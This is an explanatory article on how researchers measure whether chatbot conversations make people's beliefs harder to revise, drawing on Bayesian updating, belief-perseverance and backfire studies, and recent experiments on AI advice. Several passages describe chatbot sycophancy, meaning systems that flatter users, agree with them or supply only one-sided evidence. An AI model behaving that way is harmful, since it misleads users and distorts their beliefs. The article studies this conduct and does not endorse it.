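# Measuring Whether AI-Mediated Discourse Makes Beliefs Harder to Revise

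## What it means for a belief to become harder to revise

Belief revision means changing one's mind in response to evidence. Statisticians, philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people do it and how they ought to. A newer question is whether people revise their beliefs less readily when their information, advice and arguments reach them through artificial intelligence. "AI-mediated discourse" covers exchanges of this kind, such as asking a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe, reading a news summary that an AI system wrote, or arguing about immigration with an AI program.

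Such exchanges are now common. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Rocha, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, 2026). The actual number of people may be lower. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that counting logins and browser cookies can count the same person more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026).

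It is difficult to observe directly whether AI-mediated discourse makes people harder to persuade with evidence. A person who doesn't change their mind may be stubborn, or may have good reasons that outweigh the latest argument. Telling these apart requires a standard for how far a belief should move, and probability theory provides one.

### Belief as a probability

A probability between 0% and 100% can express how confident a person is in a claim. The probability they give the claim before seeing a piece of evidence is called the prior, and the probability they give it afterwards is called the posterior. Bayes' rule specifies what the posterior should be, given the prior and the evidence.

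The rule is easiest to apply with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 80% makes odds of 4 to 1, because 80 is four times 20. Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of exactly 1 means that the supposed evidence does neither, however vivid it is.

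Suppose a school bans phones, and Ruth, a parent, is 80% confident that the ban has raised marks. New exam results are then three times as probable if the ban did nothing as if it worked. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so Ruth's odds fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of 57%. She still thinks the ban probably worked, but she has revised her belief exactly as far as the evidence requires.

Evidence that would shift an uncertain belief should barely move one that already has strong support. At 99.9% confidence the odds are 999 to 1, and a finding that favours the other side 3 to 1 cuts them to 333 to 1, or 99.7%. Someone who still believes that smoking causes lung cancer after reading one contrary study is in this position, because one study cannot outweigh the decades of research already reflected in their prior. Resistance to revision is therefore not, by itself, a sign of faulty reasoning.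 *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI language models reason, similarly notes that it is hard to tell from any single example whether an update that fits the prior is justified or biased.

### Being surer and moving less

Responsiveness is how far evidence of a given strength moves a belief. Counting percentage points is an obvious but flawed way to measure it, and the flaw matters a good deal for research on chatbots.

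Omar, another parent, also began at 80%, but he discussed the ban with a chatbot before the exam results came out and was at 95% afterward, which is odds of 19 to 1. The results cut those odds to 19 to 3, so he should fall only to 86%. He drops 9 points and Ruth drops 23, although both gave the evidence its full weight.

Dana started at 80% and never spoke to a chatbot about the ban. She gives the results half the weight they deserve, so she falls only to about 70%.

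The difference is easier to see in the logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence should shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount, wherever they start. Results that favour the other side 3 to 1 should lower anybody's log-odds by 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. Ruth and Omar both moved by that amount, and Dana moved by half as much. The last column below is based on five more hypothetical sets of results, each equally strong and independent of the others, with everyone weighing them as before.

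| | Before | After one set of results | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds | After six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 57% | 23 | 1.10 | 0.5% |
| Omar | 95% | 86% | 9 | 1.10 | 2.5% |
| Dana | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.55 | 13% |

A researcher who counted points after one set of results would rank Omar as the most stubborn of the three, slightly ahead of Dana. The researcher would be mistaking Omar's higher confidence for lower responsiveness. After six sets, Omar has nearly caught up with Ruth, while Dana still lags behind because she discounts every new result.

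Omar's conversation could still have been harmful. To go from 4 to 1 up to 19 to 1, he needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 5. If the chatbot gave him true and relevant information of that strength, his 95% confidence was justified. If it merely agreed with him, he is now at 86% when he should be at 57%, and he may act on that belief. But the error is then in the earlier, unjustified rise in his confidence, which needs a different remedy from ignoring evidence.

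The points scale can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the chatbot had talked Omar down to 50%, the same exam results would have taken him to 25%, a fall of 25 points. The conversation would then seem to have made him more open to evidence, when it had only moved his starting point.

Log-odds have a weakness of their own at the ends of the scale. Moving from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about ten, yet few people answering a survey could say which of those numbers they meant. Someone who answers 100% has infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence can shift. Log-odds are still the better measure, but researchers have to treat answers near the ends with care.

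The strength of evidence also depends partly on its source. Suppose the unfavourable exam results had a 75% chance of appearing if the ban did nothing and a 25% chance if it worked, a ratio of 3 to 1. Now suppose Ruth suspects, at even odds, that whoever compiled the results would have published unfavourable ones no matter what. For her the chances become 87.5% and 62.5%, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1, so her confidence that the ban works should fall only to 74%. An observer who assumed 3 to 1 would conclude that Ruth is even less responsive than Dana, although Ruth has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Her suspicion may be unfair, but that is a question about her trust in the source. A study cannot distinguish distrust from a failure to update unless it asks people how reliable they think the evidence is.

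### Certainty, extremity, polarization and entrenchment

Surveys and experiments often measure something other than responsiveness, and it is easy to read their results as if they had measured it.

Certainty is how sure a person says they are of their view. It is separate from the probability they assign to a claim. An engineer who has tested a machine for years may say that it has a 50% chance of failing this winter and be very sure of that figure, while a visitor may say 50% because he has no idea. One more test result should move the visitor's estimate much further than the engineer's.

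Extremity is how far a view lies from the middle of the scale used to measure it. It differs from certainty, because people can be completely certain of a moderate position on taxes, or tick "strongly support" for a proposal they first heard of that morning. The two tend to be hard to distinguish on a probability scale, where 95% is both a confident answer and one near the end, so careful studies ask about certainty separately.

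Polarization is growing distance between the views of people or groups who started on different sides. It can arise even when everyone responds correctly to evidence, so it does not prove that people have stopped listening. If Omar is at 95% and a neighbour is at 40%, they are 55 points apart. If both then see the exam results and apply Bayes' rule perfectly, they end at 86% and 18%, which is 68 points apart, although the distance between them in log-odds has not changed. Conversely, a population in which everybody shares one view and discounts all objections shows no polarization.

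These measures can move in opposite directions within one experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions across thirty tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market, some after chatting with an AI system and some without. They defined polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions. The chat narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the usual spread of answers in a study. It also increased certainty, raising people's confidence that they had chosen well by 0.12 to 0.14 SD. Neither figure measures how those people would have responded to a good argument against their choice the following week.

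Entrenchment is a lasting decline in how much a person responds to evidence against what they already believe. Dana would not be entrenched if she gave such evidence half weight on just one distracted afternoon, but she would be if she still did so months later and had once given it more weight. On the facts given so far, Omar is not entrenched.

*Martingale Score* (He et al.) uses the word differently, defining belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leanings, regardless of the evidence. The two meanings overlap when someone discounts only unwelcome news. If Dana gave full weight to results in favour of the ban and half weight to results against it, then one of each, equally strong, would move her from 80% to 87%, when they ought to cancel out. But the paper's definition would miss someone who ignores all evidence, because that person never drifts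 towards their own side, even though they are as unresponsive as anyone can be.

### How far would the same person have moved without the AI?

The claim that AI makes beliefs harder to revise is causal. It means that, given the same evidence, a person would have changed their belief more without the AI.

Nobody can directly observe whether talking to an AI made a particular person's belief harder to revise, because the same person can't also be observed without having had the conversation. Comparing heavy chatbot users with people who avoid chatbots is a poor substitute, since the two groups probably differ in age, schooling and politics, and perhaps in how readily they changed their minds beforehand. Comparing people before and after they started using a chatbot can't separate its effect from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. The standard solution is to randomly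 assign people to talk to the AI or not. This makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the AI.

The group without AI is essential to this. Conlon and Schwardmann included one, and they note that related studies often do not compare a typical chatbot with no AI. An experiment that compares a flattering chatbot with a blunt one can show what flattery does, but not whether people would have been better off talking to neither.

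"Without the AI" also needs to be specified. Someone who does not ask a chatbot about the phone ban might search the web, ask a teacher, read a partisan newspaper or forget the matter, and AI could look harmful compared with the teacher but helpful compared with the newspaper. Comparing people "on the same evidence" means giving everyone identical evidence, which is the only clean way to test responsiveness but deliberately excludes any effect AI has on which evidence people come across in ordinary life. A person could remain perfectly responsive to evidence and still never change their mind because they never came across the evidence that would change it.

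AI could affect belief revision in several ways, which act on different steps in updating a belief. AI systems tend to agree with users, flatter them or supply arguments for what they already think (sycophancy), and people may mistake that agreement for evidence. A chatbot that mostly finds support for the user's view also leaves the user with a lopsided sample of the evidence, even if every item in it is true. When a system instead argues for its own position or that of whoever instructed it, it may move people away from their prior view as easily as further into it. AI could also change how much people trust sources, and with it the likelihood ratio they attach to what a doctor, a newspaper or the chatbot itself tells them next. Finally, because one system talks to everybody, its errors do not cancel out across a population as those of many separate advisers might. In a feedback loop that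 He and colleagues raise as a possibility, people take beliefs from models that learned from people's beliefs, ending in the collective lock-in of false ones.

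## Laboratory tests of stubborn belief before chatbots

By the 1970s psychologists were running experiments on people who fail to revise their beliefs. Their difficulty was that an observer rarely knows how far a belief ought to move, as Ruth, Omar and Dana illustrate. An exception is when all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be invented. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the belief should return to where it stood before.

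### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, later described this task as a supposed test of social sensitivity. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, then admitted that they had fixed the result in advance and at random. Participants accepted this, but those given false high scores still rated their own ability higher, and expected more future success, than those given false low scores. Observers who had watched everything, including the admission, made the same mistake about the participants. The effect mostly disappeared when the experimenters also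 explained how an impression can outlast its evidence.

Psychologists call this belief perseverance. Anderson and colleagues tested whether it extends to general theories about the world by asking whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters, a question on which few students could have had firm views. Of 70 Stanford undergraduates, 60 read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw each man's answers to five questions from a test of risk-taking. For half of them the successful man was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. All 60 wrote a page explaining the connection. The experimenters then told 40 of them that the pattern in the cases was invented and that other participants had received cases pointing the opposite way. Finally, all 70 students, including the ten who had read no cases, gave their personal beliefs about the question.

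A second experiment, with 60 more students, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. As one of the measures in both experiments, students estimated what percentage of good and bad firefighters' answers to five new questions would be risky. The scores below are the percentage for good firefighters minus the percentage for bad ones, so a positive score means a belief that risk-takers make better firefighters.

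| | Cases favoured risk-takers | Cases favoured the cautious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: explained, never told | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 |
| Experiment 1: explained, then told | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, never told | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, then told | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Experiment 2: explained, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

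Learning that the evidence was invented should have closed the gap completely. In the second experiment, a little under half of the gap remained among people who had only read the cases, and more than four-fifths remained among people who had also explained them. These fractions are rough because each group had ten people, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large difference between reading and explaining.

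The ten students who read no cases averaged 19.4, so students tended to think that risk-takers do better even without the fictitious cases. Only part of the 31.7 in the table's second row was therefore left over from those cases. The cases had left one group about 12 points above the 19.4 average and the other about 25 points below it.

Anderson and colleagues thought that explanations were part of the cause. Once someone pictures a brave firefighter pulling people from a burning building while a timid one stands by, that picture supports the theory even after researchers withdraw the two cases. In the first experiment, students who had written down a general principle of this kind held on to their beliefs more than students who had only restated the cases. This is a reason to study chatbots, which will produce a plausible explanation of almost anything on request.

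As Anderson and colleagues noted, perseverance isn't always unreasonable, because bad evidence can prompt a person to think of good reasons they had overlooked. But this can't justify both groups' beliefs, since the true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than students had first supposed.

### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

People meet evidence on both sides of a question more often than they learn that all their evidence was made up. The best-known experiment on mixed evidence is reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). They recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read two purported studies, one indicating that the death penalty deters murder and one indicating that it doesn't.

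Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, later rebuilt the procedure. Participants first read a short summary of one study and say how it has changed their attitude to the death penalty and their belief that it deters. They then read three more pages covering the study's methods, its results and some criticisms of it. In one of the studies, for example, researchers compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, and in eight pairs they found more murders in the state with the death penalty. Participants then judge the study's quality and persuasiveness, partly in a short essay, and report again how their attitude and belief have changed. They repeat these steps for the second study.

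In the original experiment, both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Although everyone had seen the same mixed evidence, each side reported holding its original belief more strongly than before.

But Lord and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of how their views had changed. Someone who has just read a study she likes may say it strengthened her view because she thinks it was a good study. If she would tick 6 out of 7 both before and after reading, she has reported a change that didn't happen. Velez and Liu (2024) report in *Confronting Core Issues* that several researchers, including Arthur Miller and colleagues in 1993, failed to reproduce the polarization when they measured attitudes directly.

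Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) looked more closely at how people's attitudes change after they read mixed evidence. Some people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao regarded as genuine polarization. Others start out neutral and end up with a moderate view, which is better described as forming an opinion. Kuhn and Lao concluded that genuine polarization does occur, but infrequently. Their data also suggested that people's own thinking, more than the evidence, produces the change. If so, some of the change in a mixed-evidence experiment would occur even if participants read nothing.

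The other half of the 1979 result has held up much better. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker. It is debatable how much people are to blame for this, and Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even polarization is compatible with unbiased evaluation. Either way, judging an argument harshly doesn't guarantee that a person will move further from its conclusion.

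In their version of the experiment, Guess and Coppock asked nearly 700 people about the death penalty on seven-point scales, before and after reading two reports. Some participants read two reports pointing the same way, some read one of each, and a comparison group read two that gave no evidence either way. Among people who began with moderate attitudes, each report that found a deterrent effect raised belief in deterrence by 0.25 points, and each report against it lowered belief by 0.24. Among people who began near either end of the scale, belief rose by 0.15, which is small enough to be chance, and fell by 0.31. Among conservatives, who usually believe in deterrence, each report against it lowered belief by half a point. Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less than beliefs about deterrence, as one might expect, because people support or oppose executions for other reasons too.

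### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

A stronger claim became popular in the 2000s, that contrary evidence makes people hold their beliefs more firmly. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, gave students arguments for and against affirmative action and gun control, and reported that attitudes hardened, especially among students who had started with the strongest views. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a similar effect for factual beliefs. When they corrected false political claims, some strongly committed people came to believe the claims more firmly, which Nyhan and Reifler named the backfire effect. The effect was narrow even in their study. Velez and Liu point out that in one of the experiments, on whether weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, it appeared only among conservatives who considered Iraq the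 country's most important issue. Nyhan and Reifler identified that group by searching the data afterwards.

A researcher who checks enough subgroups will eventually find one that moves against the evidence by chance. In a survey run days after the 2016 Orlando mass shooting, Guess and Coppock gave about 2,000 people evidence that strict gun laws are associated with less gun violence, evidence that they are associated with more, or no evidence. Evidence against gun laws seemed to increase support for them in one subgroup, the people who cared least about the issue. But the theory predicts backfire among those who care most, and the result disappeared once Guess and Coppock corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

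Larger studies mostly did not find the backfire effect. According to Velez and Liu, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce it. Kathryn Haglin had already repeated a later Nyhan and Reifler experiment, on the flu vaccine, and had not found the effect either.

Guess and Coppock also tested the idea on the minimum wage. About 1,100 people watched videos arguing for or against a rise, or an unrelated video, and then named the hourly minimum they would prefer, anywhere from nothing to $25. These are the estimated effects on that amount, after adjustment for people's earlier answers and backgrounds:

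| | Arguments for a rise | Arguments against a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +$1.51 | −$1.38 |
| Independents | +$1.22 | −$1.04 |
| Republicans | +$0.80 | −$1.05 |

Every group moved in the direction of the argument it heard. Alexander Coppock's 2023 book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, brought together many survey experiments of this kind. According to Velez and Liu, Coppock found that people moved towards the evidence by about the same amount whatever their initial views. The minimum wage results fit that pattern loosely. Republicans responded about half as much as Democrats to arguments for an increase, but that estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 226 Republicans.

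Parallel movement is good evidence against backfire, but it doesn't show that people respond as much as they should. Nobody knows how many cents a sound argument about wages should move people's answers, so the experiment has no benchmark like the 3 to 1 exam results. If every group gave the videos half the weight they deserved, the results would still look parallel.

### Why a correction can work and still fall short

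Corrections generally move beliefs towards the truth rather than backfiring, but the false claim usually keeps some influence, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Suppose a news report blames a warehouse fire on stored paint, and a later report states that there was no paint. A reader can remember the correction and still answer "burning paint" when a friend asks why there was so much black smoke, because the correction didn't offer another explanation.

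The firefighter experiments had the same pattern. In the second one, when people hadn't explained the invented cases, learning the truth removed more than half of the cases' effect. The correction helped, but it didn't return beliefs to their starting point. Researchers can find out whether a correction helps by comparing people who received it with people who saw only the false claim, but to find out whether it is complete, they need a comparison group that never saw the false claim. The same applies to corrections of things a chatbot has said.

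However, continued influence differs from entrenchment, because a reader who still mentions paint may be quite open to further evidence about the fire.

### Arguments against people's most deeply held positions

People who believed in the backfire effect still had one good objection. Researchers had chosen the issues in all these experiments, and someone who cares little about the minimum wage may be immovable on abortion or animal testing. Velez and Liu tested this objection with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. They used the model as a research tool to write what participants read, and participants learned this only at the end.

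Each participant typed in an issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. GPT-3 condensed the answer into one sentence, which participants rated on a seven-point agreement scale, and wrote arguments about the position. The positions covered 66 topics and were strongly held. In the second experiment, participants' average agreement with their own position was 6.76 out of 7, and 81% gave exactly the same rating a week later. For an issue on which the same people said they had no strong opinion, average agreement was 5.03, and 44% gave the same rating a week later.

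Velez and Liu ran five experiments, making the opposing arguments harsher as they went. The last three compared people who read an argument with people who read an irrelevant passage.

| | People | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,141 | Four one-sentence arguments: for, against or mixed | Strength of agreement unchanged; certainty slightly lower in one comparison |
| 2 | 1,313 | The same, a week after the first questions | Strength unchanged; certainty slightly lower |
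| 3 | 2,000 | A firm but civil paragraph against their position | Strength down 0.51 points (0.26 SD); certainty unchanged |
| 4 | 2,017 | A hostile paragraph | Willingness to defend the position up 0.19; willingness to bear costs for it up 0.18 |
| 5 | 1,922 | A civil or a hostile paragraph | Civil: defence down 0.22, costs unchanged. Hostile: defence unchanged, costs up 0.20 |

Conditions in the first two experiments favored polarization. Velez and Liu even told half of the participants not to worry about accuracy and to consider how each statement fitted their existing beliefs. In the first experiment, about 25% of written responses to opposing arguments were dismissive, compared with 9% of responses to friendly ones. Yet positions did not harden on average, and certainty either fell or stayed the same. In the third experiment, a single civil paragraph weakened participants' agreement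 with the position they cared about most. The effect was larger among those who knew a lot about politics, who should be the hardest to persuade according to theories of motivated reasoning.

Velez and Liu acknowledged, however, that these experiments had a serious flaw. In the first one, average certainty was 97 out of 100 before participants read anything, and 71% of them had chosen 100. Those at 100 could not report greater certainty afterward, so hardening would have been almost impossible to detect.

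Velez and Liu therefore developed two new scales. The first measures how willing people are to defend their position in settings such as a live interview or a campus speech. The second measures what they would sacrifice for it, such as a friendship or their own safety. Velez and Liu call the second scale "attitude extremity", but it measures commitment and has little to do with how far someone's answer is from the midpoint of a scale. Only about 13% of people reached the top of the first scale, and fewer than 1% reached the top of the second.

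Participants' views did polarize when their initial ratings left room to rise and the opposing arguments included insults. For example, a participant who favoured free public college read that the idea was absurd and that it was "time to stop expecting handouts". People who read attacks like this became somewhat more willing to defend their positions and make sacrifices for them.

The fifth experiment confirmed only part of this. Hostile text again increased people's willingness to bear costs, but it didn't increase their willingness to defend the position. On the costs scale, the estimated rise was 0.20 for hostile text and 0.09 for civil text, and the latter could be chance. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, so the difference between them is also uncertain. The difference is clearer for willingness to defend the position, which fell only after the civil argument. Velez and Liu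 conclude that polarization is real but depends on hostility. That seems right, though the effects were around a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

It is less clear that anyone became harder to persuade. A student who becomes more willing to lose a friend over free tuition may still be just as responsive to evidence about its cost. Velez and Liu suggest that people may simply respond to aggression with aggression. They didn't test how much new evidence changed people's views afterwards or whether the added commitment lasted, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people became harder to persuade or were only temporarily angry.

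### Designing experiments with AI

An experiment on chatbots can go wrong in all of these ways. Suppose researchers let people discuss the school phone ban with an AI system, ask how confident they are, show them the unfavourable exam results and ask again. Average confidence falls from 95% to 86%. As with Omar, this is the right response to 3-to-1 evidence, but only if the exam results caused the whole fall.

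The researchers need a comparison group that has the same conversation and answers the same questions but never sees the exam results. Suppose this group's confidence falls from 95% to 90%, because the effect of the conversation fades or because people reconsider when asked twice. Their odds have dropped from 19 to 1 to 9 to 1 without any new evidence. The exam results then account only for the remaining drop, from 9 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1. This is a factor of 1.4 instead of the expected 3, so people who seemed fully responsive to the evidence were discounting most of it.

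Asking people afterwards whether the exam results changed their minds would not reveal this, for the same reason that undermined the 1979 death penalty experiment. Repeated measurement can also mislead. Velez and Liu worried that participants who answer the same question twice within minutes may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, so in their second experiment they asked the question a week apart.

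Ceiling effects matter particularly in research on chatbots, because a conversation that makes people surer also pushes them towards the top of the scale. A ceiling can hide softening as well as hardening. On a seven-point scale, someone whose agreement would be a 9 if the scale went that far can drop to an 8 and still tick 7, and the researcher will record them as unmoved by the evidence. Finer scales help less than one might hope, since most of Velez and Liu's participants went straight to 100 when they had 101 options. Researchers can leave more room by choosing claims about which people are initially unsure, but they then learn less about the convictions that matter most to those people. Questions about what people would do for a belief also leave room, but they measure commitment, which may not track how people respond to evidence.

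Finally, as with Omar and his neighbour, we can learn very little about whether people revised their beliefs from the fact that they still disagree after seeing the evidence. In Guess and Coppock's experiment, arguments for a higher minimum wage led both Democrats and Republicans to favour a higher one, but also widened the gap between the two groups' preferred wages by about 71 cents.

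## Statistical tests for biased or sluggish updating

Guess and Coppock could show that people moved towards the arguments they heard about the minimum wage, but not whether they moved far enough, because nobody knew how strong the arguments were as evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. They can give people evidence of known strength and compare each change of belief with the change Bayes' rule requires. Or they can look for patterns that should not appear in the beliefs of someone who follows Bayes' rule, however strong the evidence.

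### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, asked people how likely various statements of political fact were to be true. Over several rounds, a computer told them "true" or "false", and they knew it was right three times in four on average. Each message therefore had a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, like the exam results Ruth saw. After each message, people gave a new probability, under a payment scheme that gave them the best chance of winning money if they answered honestly.

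With evidence of this kind, Bayes' rule becomes a simple equation in log-odds:

log-odds after = δ × log-odds before + β × log of the likelihood ratio.

For someone who follows the rule exactly, δ and β both equal 1. Ruth and Omar have a β of 1, and Dana, who gives evidence half its proper weight, has a β of 0.5. Hill's participants updated by about 73% of the full amount, so they treated a 3-to-1 message as if it were about 2.2 to 1.

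Hill couldn't distinguish people's learning from perfect use of Bayes' rule when a message agreed with their initial beliefs, but they updated too little when it disagreed. Even so, the two sides did not polarize, because people who discount unwelcome evidence still move towards it, and on average beliefs converged on the truth. Supporters of a party were no more biased than independents who had started with the same beliefs. People were more cautious in learning how well they had done on an IQ quiz than in learning political facts, and least cautious in learning an abstract fact in which they had no stake.

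The drawback is that evidence in conversation doesn't usually come with a stated error rate. A news story about petrol prices has none, for example, and two readers can reasonably disagree about what it implies for inflation. Hill's 73% measures how people weigh evidence when its meaning isn't open to dispute.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, applied the method to people's beliefs about an AI system. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants could answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw whether the AI had been right. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. After every round, participants said how likely the AI was to be right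 next time.

The more experience people feel they already have with an AI, the less one more answer should change their estimate of its accuracy. Biswas and colleagues therefore asked participants in advance what they would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one. A participant who starts at 60% and expects to move to 64% or 54% is reasoning as if she had already seen nine of the AI's answers, because a tenth would shift the average by those amounts. The researchers used these replies to calculate the Bayesian change for every round, then regressed the actual changes on the calculated ones. The slope was 0.52, compared with the 1 expected under Bayes' rule, and it was between 0.47 and 0.49 when they relaxed their rules about whose replies to include.

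This benchmark is unusual because it comes partly from the participants themselves. A person who says at the outset that nothing the AI does will change her mind much gets a very small benchmark, so she can have a slope of 1 while hardly moving. The slope therefore measures whether people updated as much as they had implied they would. The main estimate uses fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds, because many advance replies failed the researchers' checks. The study also measures beliefs about an AI's accuracy, which may behave differently from beliefs about vaccines or immigration.

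### Many reports that don't move at all

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same team, reports that 67.3% of the changes were exactly zero. The slope was 0.494 over all rounds in the reanalysis, but 0.949 among the rounds in which people changed their answer. People usually left their answer alone and moved it by roughly the right amount when they did change it, rather than taking a half-sized step each time, as a slope of one half suggests. The "gate" in the title refers to whether people change their answer at all, which has to be settled before how far they move it.

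Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people learn almost perfectly whenever they update, because a person's belief may change while their report stays the same. For example, suppose a man should raise his belief by 4 points after each correct answer, but he privately raises it by 2 and rounds to the nearest five when he reports. Starting from 60, his private belief goes to 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70, and he reports 60, 65, 65, 70 and 70. Over the five rounds his reports rise 10 points when they should have risen 20, which correctly shows that he updates at half speed. But in the two rounds when his report changed, it rose by 5 points instead of 4, so looking only at those rounds would wrongly suggest that he over-reacts.

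Rounding is unlikely to explain everything. Some people gave the same answer in all ten rounds of every task, even though the AI's results should have surprised them about as much as they surprised other participants. At the end of a task, their beliefs were on average 29.5 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for other participants, so accurate initial beliefs don't explain why they never changed their answers. Some may just have grown tired of moving a slider.

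Researchers testing whether chatbots make people less responsive to evidence should report how many people revised their beliefs at all, as well as the average slope. If a chatbot stopped a minority of users from updating and left the rest as responsive as before, the average slope could be the same as if every user had become slightly more sluggish.

The size of the response can also depend on whether a person's initial belief agrees with the evidence. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (the "data-generating process", or whatever produces the evidence), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI system then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer.

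| Belief that the person was over 21 | AI's advice | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | Rose from 2.5% to 31.8% |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | Fell from 97.6% to 77.6% |
| Above about 62% | Over 21 | No detectable change |
| Below about 31% | Under 21 | No detectable change |

When the AI contradicted participants, those who had been nearly certain changed their beliefs the most. Those it only mildly contradicted moved by about 8 points. When participants already clearly agreed with the AI, its advice made them no more certain on average. Participants left 78.6% of their answers unchanged, and 32 of the 377 never changed an answer.

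The AI in Kovach and colleagues' study labelled 83% of the people over 21 correctly and wrongly said "over" for 30% of those under 21, so "over" had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Under Bayes' rule, that label should have raised a participant's estimate that someone was over 21 from 2.5% to only about 7%, or from 70% to about 87%. Participants instead over-reacted at 2.5% and did not react at 70%, and a single slope would average the two responses. Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how often the AI was right, but this made little difference to how they updated. The Bayesian calculation assumes that the AI and the participant make unrelated mistakes. If they misjudge the same photographs, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence, and staying at 70% is more reasonable than the calculation suggests.

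A simple rule fits the data better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. People seem to keep their belief if it already agrees with the advice, and otherwise move part of the way to the nearest belief that would agree. With the weight that Kovach and colleagues estimated, a person who thinks there is a 10% chance that a stranger is over 21, and is then told "over 21", moves a little more than halfway to 50%, ending at about 32%. The surest people gave way most, which is not what we would expect from entrenchment. However, they were guessing strangers' ages, typically within four seconds, and had no reason to be attached to their first answer.

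### Predicting where a belief will go

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know how strong a piece of evidence was. For example, an hour's conversation with a chatbot has no known likelihood ratio. Researchers can still test whether people's beliefs drift in a predictable direction, which should not happen under Bayes' rule.

Before Ruth sees the exam results, she is 80% confident that the phone ban raised marks. Good results have a 75% chance if the ban worked and a 25% chance if it didn't, so she should expect good results with a probability of 65%. Good results would raise her confidence to 92%, and bad results would lower it to 57%. Her confidence is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger, and the average weighted by probability is 80%. It has to be, because if she expected to end up at 85% on average, she would already have reason to be 85% confident. Statisticians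 call this the martingale property, which means that the average of the beliefs a person might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by probability, equals the belief they hold now.

The Martingale Score, which He and colleagues proposed, measures departures from this property. It is the slope from a regression of the change in belief on the prior:

change in belief = M × prior + constant + error.

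With b for the prior and Δb for the change, the estimate is

M = Σ(Δb − mean Δb)(b − mean b) / Σ(b − mean b)².

Bayes' rule predicts a score of zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, as if people were reinforcing what they already thought. At a score of 0.1, the gap between beliefs in two claims that start 50 points apart grows by 5 points on average.

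He et al. calculated the score for six AI models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models reasoned about forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions that people had posted on the forum r/ChangeMyView to invite counterarguments, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper. Because models are poor at stating their own confidence, a second model acted as the judge, reading the reasoning and rating how strongly each step supported the claim. Two human raters did the same for about twenty problems each, and their ratings correlated with the main judge's at 0.88 and 0.72.

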